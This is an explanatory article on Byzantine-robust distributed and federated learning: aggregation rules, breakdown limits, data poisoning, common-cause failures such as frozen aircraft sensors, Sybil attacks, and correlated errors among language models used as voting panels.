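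*Momentum* reduces the noise without larger mini-batches. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. The average is updated as m_new = β·m_old + (1 − β)·g, where g is the latest gradient and β is a number such as 0.9. If the noise is independent from round to round and the parameters change slowly, β = 0.9 eventually reduces the variance of the noise to (1 − β)/(1 + β) = 1/19 of its original value. The healthy reports are then about 4.4 times closer together. In the example, they would range from about 0.02 to 0.08, and two faulty workers could pull the median no lower than about 0.04, so the parameter would still move in the right direction.

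*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proposed combining worker momentum with *centred clipping*, which limits how much any one report can change the result. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, calculated how much momentum helps. In the simplest case, the error that remains after long training is of order κ(σ² + G²) without momentum and κG² with it, where σ² is the variance of the noise. They also proved that neither result can be improved for (f, κ)-robust rules in general.

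Running averages contain old gradients, computed for parameters that the server has since changed. Ruan and colleagues therefore move β closer to 1 only as the learning rate falls. Momentum also doesn't reduce G², because differences between the workers' data don't cancel out over time. In their tests without an attack, momentum nearly closed the gap to plain averaging when the workers had similar data and noisy gradients, but made almost no difference when the data differed and the gradients had little noise.

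### Guessing f

The trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and nearest-neighbour mixing all need a value for f, which the operator has to guess. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues showed that limits similar to theirs for a single aggregation apply to a whole training run. They studied a version of federated learning in which each device takes several training steps by itself and then sends its updated model to the server.

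If a rule protects against f faulty devices but the actual number, a, is higher, there are cases in which the loss grows without limit, whatever the starting point and learning rate. If a is at most f, training can converge, but every such rule has cases in which the average squared gradient stays at or above f·G²/(n − a − f). Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor of this lower bound.

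Overestimating the number of faulty devices, f, reduces accuracy even if no device misbehaves. Suppose 16 healthy devices train a model with one parameter. The best value is 0 for nine of them and −1 for the other seven, so the best compromise is −7/16. If the operator sets f = 7, the aggregation rule must allow for those seven being faulty. The other nine would then be the whole healthy group, and because their reports have zero spread, the rule must match them exactly. Training ends at 0 and ignores almost half of the healthy devices.

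Chen and colleagues also tested the trimmed mean with 16 devices on a task of sorting photographs into ten classes, where guessing is right 10% of the time. The faulty devices sent random numbers.

| Operator's f | No faults, very different data | No faults, similar data | Four faults, very different data | Four faults, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
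| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 77.7% | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With four faulty devices, setting f one too low reduces accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points, while setting it one too high reduces accuracy by less than 5. An operator who is unsure should therefore guess high, especially if the devices have similar data. When their data differ greatly, a high guess can reduce accuracy substantially, as when setting f to 7 instead of 0 with no faulty devices lowers it by 22 points.

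The median doesn't require a guess for f, but it has a worse κ. With 100 healthy workers, its κ is 0.96, compared with 0.11 for a trimmed mean set to f = 10.

### What recent work still uses

The rules from 2017 and 2018 are now mostly used as components of larger methods. In 2026, Ruan and colleagues still tested Krum, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median, but with workers that send momentum. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies nearest-neighbour mixing before the trimmed mean or either median, in a system where workers compress their messages. This method also requires fewer than half of the workers to be faulty.

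*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) deals with servers that contact only some of the workers each round. Even if most workers are healthy, most of those contacted in a given round may be faulty. If 30 of 100 workers are faulty and the server picks five at random, at least three of the five are faulty in about 16% of rounds. Earlier methods required the server to contact more workers each round than there were faulty ones in total. The 2026 work uses *variance reduction*, another way to make healthy gradients less noisy, and its method converges even if the server contacts only one, possibly faulty, worker per round. The two-worlds argument still applies to all the workers together, so this method can tolerate a faulty majority in some rounds but not in the whole group.

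## Why can learning fail before half of the workers are faulty?

Suppose five sensors locate a ship. Three measure only how far east it is, and two measure only how far north. The designers expect at most one faulty sensor. If the two northern readings are 10 and 20 kilometres, at least one is wrong, but the server can't tell which, because the other three sensors don't measure how far north the ship is. The two-worlds argument applies here even though four of the five sensors are healthy.

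A single fault couldn't cause this ambiguity among five thermometers in one room, because the thermometers common to both possible healthy groups would be enough to determine the temperature. The ship's two possible healthy groups also share three sensors, but none of the three measures the quantity in dispute.

Training has the same weakness when healthy workers hold different data (*heterogeneity*). If only two of ten hospitals have images of a rare skin disease, and they label them differently, the server can't tell from the other eight hospitals' gradients which of the two is mistaken. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes this problem as a server's inability to distinguish faulty workers from healthy ones with outlying losses.

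### How much the nodes' information must overlap

In 2020, Gupta and Vaidya worked out when a server can find exactly the decision that is best for the healthy nodes. Their condition is *2f-redundancy*, which means that any n − 2f healthy nodes must determine the same answer as any group of n − f healthy nodes that contains them. The server can at best look for n − f nodes that are consistent with one another, and f of those may be faulty, so only n − 2f are certain to be healthy.

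For the ship, n − 2f is three, and the three eastern sensors don't determine its position. A third northern sensor would solve the problem, because n − 2f would then be four, and any four of the six sensors include at least one of each kind.

In training, redundancy holds if every worker's data come from the same distribution and each worker's loss is the average over that whole distribution. Liu and colleagues note that this rarely happens in practice, so they allow some error. Under *(2f, ε)-redundancy*, removing up to f nodes from a healthy group of n − f moves the best decision by at most ε. A deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε only if this property holds. When it does, the following method achieves an error of at most 2ε.

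1. The server computes the best decision for every group of n − f nodes.
2. It compares each group's decision with the best decisions for all its subgroups of n − 2f nodes, and notes the largest distance.
3. It chooses the group for which this distance is smallest.

The chosen group shares at least n − 2f members with any healthy group of n − f. Each group's decision lies within ε of the best decision for those shared members, so the two decisions are at most 2ε apart. Liu and colleagues don't recommend the method for real use. Even with ten nodes and f = 3, the server has to check 120 groups with 35 subgroups each.

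### Measuring how much healthy gradients differ

Redundancy is hard to check for a real model, so research on training usually describes heterogeneity through the gradients. *Fixing by Mixing* proved its guarantee by assuming that the spread of the healthy gradients never exceeds some number G², whatever the model's parameters are. Even very simple problems violate this assumption. Suppose two workers fit a line y = θx, where one has only the data point (1, 0) and the other has only (0, 1). Their gradients are θ and 0, so the spread is θ²/4, which has no upper limit.

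Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, used a looser condition called *(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity*. It requires that, for all parameters θ,

average of ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² over the healthy workers i ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²,

where Lᵢ is worker i's loss and L_H is the average loss of the healthy workers. G limits how much the workers disagree at the best compromise, where the average gradient is zero. B limits how fast the disagreement can grow as the model moves away from that point. In the example with the line, the average gradient is θ/2, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

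Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error under this condition unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

With B = 0, this is the familiar limit of one half. With B = 1, it is one third. Even below the limit, the guaranteed error can't be smaller than

(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

The error here is the healthy workers' average loss minus its minimum, and μ is a lower limit on how sharply that loss curves. The table shows how the middle factor grows when three of ten workers are faulty.

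| B² | Breakdown point | Most faults among 100 workers | Error factor for n = 10, f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2/5 | 39 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 24 | No finite error |
| 4 | 1/6 | 16 | No finite error |

### Why the limit falls

The proof gives the server two candidate sets of healthy workers. The first f workers have one kind of loss, the last f have another, and the n − 2f in the middle are healthy in both cases. We can see how it works with three workers, one of which may be faulty, and a model with one parameter:

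- Worker 1's loss is (θ − 10)².
- Worker 2's loss is θ²/100.
- Worker 3's loss is θ².

If worker 3 is faulty, the best compromise between workers 1 and 2 is θ = 9.9, but if worker 1 is faulty, the best value for workers 2 and 3 is θ = 0. The server receives the same three losses either way. Worker 2 is healthy in both cases, but its loss is so flat that it changes by only about 1 between the two answers, while each of the other losses changes by about 98.

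Both candidate pairs satisfy the condition with G = 1 and B = 1. They still do if we change worker 1's loss to (θ − 100)² and worker 2's to θ²/10,000, but the two possible answers are then 0 and 99.99. By shifting worker 1's loss farther and flattening worker 2's more, we can move the answers as far apart as we like without increasing G or B. So no algorithm can guarantee a bound on its error when one worker in three is faulty and B = 1.

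If B were 0, worker 2's loss would have to curve as sharply as the others'. With all three losses as steep as θ² and G = 1, the minimum of worker 1's loss could be at most 1 away from the others', and the two possible answers would be at most 0.5 apart. For values of B in between, the middle workers' losses can be somewhat flatter than the rest but not arbitrarily flat, so the error stays finite until f/n reaches the limit. Ruan and colleagues later based a lower bound on the same difference in curvature, using just two healthy workers.

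The theorem describes the worst case among problems with a given G and B, so a particular training run with B = 1 may well succeed even when more than a third of its workers are faulty.

Earlier results required similar conditions but did not show that they were necessary. Liu and colleagues analysed a rule that discards the f longest gradients and adds up the rest. Their guarantee holds only when f/n is below 1/(1 + 2r), where r is the ratio of the sharpest curvature in any healthy worker's loss to the flattest curvature in the average loss. Since r is at least 1, this limit is at most one third. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2r − 1 is always large enough, and substituting this into their own limit also gives 1/(1 + 2r). But this value of B can be much larger than necessary, since workers with identical data have B = 0 however large r is.

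### Can real rules reach the limit?

Allouah and colleagues also proved that when κB² is below 1, gradient descent with any (f, κ)-robust rule brings the average squared gradient to at most κG²/(1 − κB²) after long training. For a rule with the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), the requirement becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

However, Allouah and colleagues know of no rule with that κ. With 100 workers and 10 faults, the theoretical limit allows any B² below 8, but the trimmed mean's proved κ of 0.84 only covers B² up to about 1.2. Nearest-neighbour mixing gives an error of the right order but not the best breakdown point. The guaranteed speed of training also falls by the factor 1 − κB². They also saw a slowdown in their experiments, and they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

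In one experiment, ten healthy workers trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to recognise handwritten digits. Each had images of only one digit, the most extreme heterogeneity possible for this task. Between one and nine additional workers were faulty and sent gradients with the sign reversed. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing and then the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed to converge when there were four or more faulty workers, which is more than a quarter of the total.

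In the experiment, some of the strongest methods then available failed against one of the simplest attacks, even with a healthy majority of ten to four. A limit of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2, but the experiment can't show that heterogeneity made success impossible beyond that point, because the four rules may have failed earlier than the best possible rule would.

Training went better in a second experiment, in which seven healthy workers, each with one data point, and three faulty ones fitted a linear regression. It converged under all four attacks, though more slowly than without faults. This convergence couldn't be explained by the older theory, because no finite G exists for such problems in general. In a larger version with 20 healthy workers and up to 19 faulty ones, the new upper bound followed the shape of the measured errors. But when more than a quarter of the workers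 were faulty, the bound was higher than the loss at the start of training, so it was too loose to be useful.

### Networks without a server

Some systems have no server. In *gossip* protocols, each node repeatedly moves its parameters closer to those of its neighbours until all nodes hold roughly the same average. A node receives reports only from its neighbours, so a healthy majority in the whole network may not help it.

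In one example, thirty nodes form three groups of ten. Each node is linked to the other nine in its group and to two nodes in each other group. Groups 1 and 2 are healthy and start with the values 0 and 10, so their true average is 5. Group 3 is faulty and reports −10 to group 1.

A node in group 1 receives 10 from two outside neighbours and −10 from two others. It would receive the same values if group 3 were healthy and group 2 faulty, but the correct average would then be −5, so the node has no basis for choosing to move up or down. Nodes in group 2 are equally unable to choose a direction if group 3 reports 20 to them. Only two of each healthy node's thirteen neighbours are faulty, but their values cancel out those from its only two neighbours in the other healthy group.

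Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, turned this into a general limit. They measure how well the healthy nodes are linked by the *algebraic connectivity* μ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix (the Laplacian) that describes the network. It is close to zero if only a few links hold two parts of the network together. Let b be the largest number of faulty neighbours that any healthy node has. To guarantee that communication brings the healthy nodes closer to their true average, an algorithm needs

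2b < μ₂.

In the example, μ₂ is 4 and b is 2, so the condition narrowly fails. Larger groups wouldn't help. With 1,000 nodes in each group and the same number of links between groups, μ₂ would still be 4, and two faulty neighbours among about 1,000 could defeat any algorithm.

If every node is linked to every other, μ₂ equals the number of healthy nodes and b equals the number of faulty ones. There must then be more than twice as many healthy nodes as faulty ones, so fewer than a third of all nodes can be faulty. This is the same limit that applies to nodes reaching agreement without a server or signatures.

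Gaucher and colleagues warn that a specific network may tolerate more faults than the formula allows. They proved only that for any μ₂ ≤ 2b, there is some network where every algorithm fails, so no guarantee based on μ₂ and b alone can be better. Another measure of the network might give a higher limit for some layouts.

The new practical rule requires 4b < μ₂, which in a complete network means that fewer than one fifth of the nodes are faulty. Each node computes the differences between its neighbours' parameters and its own, then shrinks the largest differences before adding them all up. An earlier method could guarantee robustness against only about 1% faulty nodes in a complete network with 100 healthy ones. Some versions of the new rule reach the optimal limit, but they require knowing which nodes are faulty, and nobody has yet found a practical one.

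### Is false data as harmful as a false gradient?

The limits so far assume that a faulty worker can send any gradient. Critics have called this unrealistic when trusted organisations own the machines. A more plausible threat is *data poisoning*, in which a worker runs the correct program on misleading data.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the two are equally harmful. They studied *personalised* federated learning, where each user has a model of their own and a penalty keeps it close to a shared global model. Suppose an attacker can steer the global model to some target by sending false gradients. The theorem states that the attacker can then also bring it as close as they like to that target with a false dataset, and vice versa. It requires that:

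- the loss functions are convex and the learning rate is constant;
- the attacker's gradients settle down to a fixed value;
- any user who supplies enough consistent data gets a personal model close to the one they want, whatever the others do.

The proof converts the gradient attack into a poisoned dataset in two steps. The first step is to find a personal model that would produce the attacker's final gradient. The attacker then labels a large dataset according to that model. The system learns from this dataset as it would from any other user's data, so training produces that personal model and its effect on the global model.

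Because of the equivalence, limits on learning under gradient attacks also apply to poisoned data. One such limit is that when F of N users are faulty, even if they are a minority, no algorithm can guarantee a global model closer to the honest users' average than F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement between two honest users. If three of ten users are faulty, this limit is 3/7 of that disagreement, however much data the honest users supply.

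Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested the idea on handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and one attacker tried to make the model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. The attack worked with 2,000 false data points, compared with 60,000 honest ones. This system used a penalty based on squared distances, which makes the global model an average of the users' models. The gradient version of the attack failed when the penalty was based on plain distances, which acts more like a geometric median.

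Deep neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Many parameter settings compute the same function, so a user has no single preferred model. The theory still covers networks in which only the last layer is trained and the others stay fixed.

### Performance on new data

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found that false gradients can also be worse than false data for how well a model *generalises*, meaning how much its performance drops on data it hasn't seen. Most of the theory concerns how well the model fits the healthy workers' training data.

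The analysis uses *uniform stability*, the most that a model's loss on any example can change when one healthy training example is replaced. A stable algorithm doesn't depend much on the particular examples it was trained on, so it performs similarly on new data. With convex losses and a rule that averages the n − f most consistent gradients, poisoned data adds instability of order f/(n − f). When a third or more of the workers are faulty, arbitrary gradients add instability of order at least √(f/(n − 2f)). For seven faulty workers out of fifteen, these expressions are about 0.9 and 2.6, and the gap widens as n grows and f approaches n/2.

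In the example behind the proof, half of the healthy workers pull a parameter up and the other half pull it down. The faulty workers choose values that make the rule discard all the reports from one side. They also watch all the messages, and if even one training example changes, they switch their reports so that the parameter moves the other way. A worker that only poisons data can't do this, because it must choose its dataset before training starts and its gradients can't be larger than the loss function allows.

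Boudou and colleagues simulated this with 15 workers, one to seven of them faulty. In every case, the gradient attack harmed generalisation more than the worst data poisoning did. This included the cases with less than a third of the workers faulty, for which they haven't proved a gap of this order. The simulations are artificial worst cases and don't show how large the difference would be in an ordinary training run.

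The result doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, which, as Boudou and colleagues point out, covers ordinary training without a robust rule. For robust rules, earlier work found that both kinds of attack do similar damage to the fit on training data, and the new gap concerns only generalisation. This gap gives operators a reason to make workers prove cryptographically that their gradients come from data they committed to in advance. Such proofs would limit faulty workers to data poisoning, although they can't show that the data are true.

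### Healthy workers that look faulty

A robust rule limits the influence of unusual gradients because they may be faulty, but sometimes they come from healthy workers. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) acknowledges that filtering out outliers may discard minority perspectives and describes a fundamental trade-off between inclusivity and robustness. According to *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), Touat and colleagues found that standard robust methods can exclude healthy participants with statistically rare data, particularly from minority groups. The resulting model may work poorly for the people whose data the rule excluded.

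*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) examined which institutions lose influence in practice, using real medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping all gave less influence to whichever institution sent the most atypical updates. For heart disease, this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, with 6% of the data. For breast cancer and skin lesions, larger institutions tended to lose influence instead, so a hospital can't protect itself just by contributing more patients' data.

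Weighting each hospital in proportion to its data can let one hospital outweigh a healthy majority. One hospital held 53.4% of the skin images, so with these weights it alone determined the weighted median and geometric median. When that hospital was the attacker, the attack itself lowered the accuracy of the rules that depend on weights by 16 to 25 percentage points. Without weights, the attack lowered the robust rules' accuracy by only 2 to 4 points, while losing the hospital's honest data lowered it by another 7.5 to 10.

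Plain averaging protects minorities only while no worker is faulty, since a single faulty worker can harm them along with everyone else. With Byzantine-tolerant aggregation, operators can reduce the harm to minorities by setting f no higher than they need to.

Another approach is to combine reports before filtering them. Nearest-neighbour mixing does this, and so does *bucketing*, which puts the workers into small random groups and applies the robust rule to the groups' averages. Averaging makes an unusual healthy gradient stand out less, but a single faulty report can spoil a whole bucket. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) calculates that buckets of two can lower a rule's breakdown point from one half to one quarter. Among 100 workers, 25 faulty ones in different buckets would spoil half of the 50 averages.

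Bucketing also needs enough participants. Malkani notes that the number of buckets must be more than twice the number of faults. To tolerate one faulty hospital, a group needs at least three buckets of two, or six hospitals, so four are too few.

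## How do most of the nodes come to be faulty at once?

A guarantee that holds while fewer than half of the nodes are faulty is only as good as the reason for expecting that. The usual reason is a calculation with independent failures. Suppose each node fails with a probability of 10%, whatever the others do. With five nodes, the probability that three, four or five of them fail is

10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

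or about 0.9%. With eleven nodes, the probability of a faulty majority is 0.03%, and with 21 it is about one in 740,000. On this reckoning, designers can make the risk as small as they like by adding more nodes, even rather unreliable ones.

Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a shared defect, such as a bug in the software all the nodes run, makes them all fail together.

| Nodes | Risk of a faulty majority, independent failures only | Risk with a 1% chance of a shared defect |
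|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.85% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 21 | 0.00014% | 1.00% |

Adding nodes never brings the risk below 1%. Beyond about eleven nodes, the designers would do better to spend their money on making the shared defect less likely.

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several nodes fail together because they share a defect, an input or an environment. Such failures can be hard to anticipate. In this example, each node fails alone about ten times as often as it fails with all the others, so an operator could watch the system for a long time and see only separate failures. The correlation between two nodes' failures is only 0.08, where 0 means they fail independently and 1 means they always fail together.

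Systems that need more than two thirds of their nodes healthy tolerate fewer faults than those that need only a majority, so they can exceed their limit more easily even without a shared defect. If four nodes each fail independently 10% of the time, two or more are faulty about 5% of the time, and a protocol like PBFT tolerates only one faulty node out of four.

### Programs written separately

Identical copies of a program share every bug. One remedy is *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write a version of the program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions, and a voter takes the majority result. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

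Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students had instructions not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new tests and compared the output with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

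The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs by students at different universities also failed together. One program from Irvine failed on 936 tests, and one from Virginia failed on 325 of those, compared with about two expected by chance.

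Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. The two researchers suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and that compilers and tests tend to catch individual slips but miss common misconceptions.

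A majority vote among all 27 programs would have been right on every test, since no more than eight failed on any one. Few projects could pay for 27 versions, so three is more realistic. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two programs in a group of three fail together on about 37 tests in a million, averaged over every possible group. A single program fails on about 700, so voting still cuts the failure rate by a factor of roughly 19. If the programs failed independently, the rate for three would be only about one in a million.

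Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Using students is an obvious weakness, but the program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

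Independence matters most in life-critical systems, which require extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment, however large, can justify assuming independence at those rates. A shared fault that appears less than once in a billion hours of operation will probably not show up in any test of practical length.

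### Two frozen sensors out of three

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao. The aircraft had three sensors for its *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wings. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall, so the flight computers push the nose down when the measured angle exceeds a threshold.

According to the *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, all three sensors worked at take-off. About eight minutes later, at an outside temperature of −35 °C, sensors 1 and 2 froze, and their recorded values stayed at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. The computers continuously compared each sensor with the mean of all three and were designed to reject one that was too far from it. They used only sensors 1 and 2 to control the aircraft, unless they had rejected one of them.

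The frozen values caused no trouble at first. But the threshold falls as an aircraft flies faster, and it had dropped to 4.2 degrees by the time the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. The computers' value was 0.3 degrees above that, so they pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute, and it lost about 4,000 feet before the crew could level off.

About a minute after the dive began, the computers' check for faulty sensors rejected the data from sensor 3 because it differed too much from the data from the other two. The summary *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* confirms that sensor 3 was the only one that hadn't frozen. Its rejection didn't cause the dive, since the computers were already relying on the two frozen sensors.

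If two sensors are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5, the mean is 3.5. Each stuck sensor is 1 degree from the mean, and the working one is 2 degrees from it. Whatever the third sensor reads, it is twice as far from the mean as each of the two that agree. The median would not have helped either, because it would have been the stuck value.

The fault message in the cockpit also pointed to sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew did so, but it had no effect. The technicians then looked at the actual values and suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. Almost an hour after the dive, the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2. This deactivated the protection, so they no longer had to hold the stick back to stay level. They landed safely in Munich.

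Two frozen sensors had already contributed to a fatal accident six years earlier. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report, workers at Perpignan in France rinsed an A320 with water, probably without masking its sensors properly. Three days later, on 27 November 2008, water inside sensors 1 and 2 froze during a check flight and held them at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees. The pilots slowed down at low altitude to test the stall protection, which never activated because the frozen values stayed below the threshold. Sensor 3 set off a stall warning, but the crew lost control. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French investigator BEA, reports that all seven people on board died.

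Weather made the sensors fail together in one case and a rinse did in the other, and neither cause would show up in the failure rate of a single sensor. After the Lufthansa incident, the European regulator concluded that certain types of sensor were more vulnerable to harsh conditions than a newer one. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) orders airlines to replace sensors of these older types in the captain's and first officer's positions, but allows one to remain in the third position. With that mixture, a weakness found only in the older type can disable only one of the three sensors.

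### One party posing as many nodes

An attacker can also gain a majority by adding faulty nodes, without breaking any healthy ones. Suppose 60 phones train a shared model, and anyone can join by opening an account. An attacker who opens 61 accounts and runs a small program behind each one controls a majority of the 121 nodes. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many nodes.

The calculation that assumes independent failures doesn't apply here, because the attacker chooses how many nodes are faulty. Recruiting more honest phones doesn't solve the problem if accounts are free, since the attacker can open more too. The server can't just look for duplicate reports either, because the false nodes can add a little noise to make their reports differ from each other as much as those of real phones do.

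Operators therefore have to limit who can join or make each identity expensive. Ten hospitals that train a model together can check that each member is a real hospital. Proof of work makes it expensive to control a majority of the computing power, although the attack on Ethereum Classic showed that renting a majority can be affordable.

Even if every node is real and its owner is known, there may be fewer independent parties than nodes. Ronin's bridge had nine validators, but an intruder in one company's systems could sign for five of them. To work out how many nodes may fail together, a designer should therefore count owners, administrators and software suppliers as well as machines.

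### An unlucky draw

Chance alone can also produce a faulty majority when a server contacts only some of its nodes in each round, as it usually must with phones that are often offline or low on battery. If 30% of a large pool is faulty and the server draws ten nodes at random, at least half the sample is faulty in about 15% of rounds.

The table gives the probability that at least half of the sample is faulty.

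| Faulty share of the pool | 10 nodes drawn | 20 nodes drawn | 50 nodes drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.26% | 0.0002% |
| 30% | 15% | 4.8% | 0.24% |
| 40% | 37% | 24% | 9.8% |

Larger samples help a lot when the pool is mostly healthy, and much less when the faulty share is close to half. A Sybil attacker can raise that share by adding false accounts. Adding 400 to a pool of 600 healthy phones makes 40% of the pool faulty, and a sample of 50 then fails about one round in ten.

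Training also takes many rounds, and in any of them at least half of the drawn nodes could be faulty. If 30% of all nodes are faulty and ten are drawn each round, the probability of this happening at least once in the first 20 rounds is 96%. Drawing 50 nodes only delays it, because the probability over 1,000 rounds is still about 91%.

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, point out that most Byzantine-robust methods for federated learning assume that every node takes part in every round. If only some nodes are drawn for a round, most of those drawn may be faulty. Some newer methods can survive such rounds because an unlucky draw, unlike a shared defect, leaves the healthy majority in the pool intact.

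### Language models as voters

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose treating AI models as nodes. Instead of relying on one model for an important decision, a system would run 3f + 1 of them on the same input, so four models to tolerate one faulty one. It would act only on an answer that enough of them support, using either a simple vote or a protocol such as PBFT. A faulty model here can be one that an attacker controls or one that just gets the answer wrong.

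deVadoss and Artzt recognise that copies of one model could all fail in the same way. They recommend isolating the models from each other and varying their designs, training data, hardware and suppliers, and they cite N-version programming as a precedent. In one of their examples, a self-driving car has five modules. Four identify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag and one as a person, so the car drives on. That is right if the object is a bag. But if it is a person and the four share a blind spot, the car receives exactly the same votes.

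So the proposal depends on how often different models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred language models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

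Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Buying from several suppliers is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems, and better models won't necessarily err more independently, although they will make fewer mistakes.

These percentages don't show how often a majority is wrong, because they cover only questions that both models had already failed. A tempting wrong option would also attract human voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors affect the vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

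Individually, the models were wrong about a third of the time. Kohli calculates that if their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right on about 94% of the pairs. It was right on 72%, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. On the other 28%, at least five of the nine models were wrong, so there was no healthy majority. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

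Kohli sums this up as an effective number of votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. It can never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many similar models join the panel.

A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) helps explain why a larger panel would still lose votes. If each model is right with probability p, and the correlation between any two models' errors is φ, the variance of the share of correct models never falls below p(1 − p)φ. With Kohli's numbers, this share has a mean of about 68% and a standard deviation of at least 29 percentage points, so it can easily fall below half on a difficult question. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would shrink towards zero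 as the panel grew.

Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because a third of Kohli's pairs came from those that human annotators disagreed on most. But the panel also failed to beat its best member on two other sets of sentences, with only about two effective votes on each. Weighting the models by their accuracy hardly helped, even with access to the correct answers.

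Other studies have found similar overlaps in quite different tasks:

- On questions about Colombian law, models that gave a wrong answer chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote couldn't pick it out.
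- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies predicted the outcomes of 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.
- Five models that looked for cryptographic software were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, according to *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026). This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it comes from how often the models agreed, and they also agree when they are all right.

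Comparing voting with the best single model is a little unfair, because an operator needs questions with known answers to find out which model is best. Kohli's panel was still about four percentage points more accurate than its average member. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, voting among different models helps, but much less than the number of voters would suggest.

### Faults that spread

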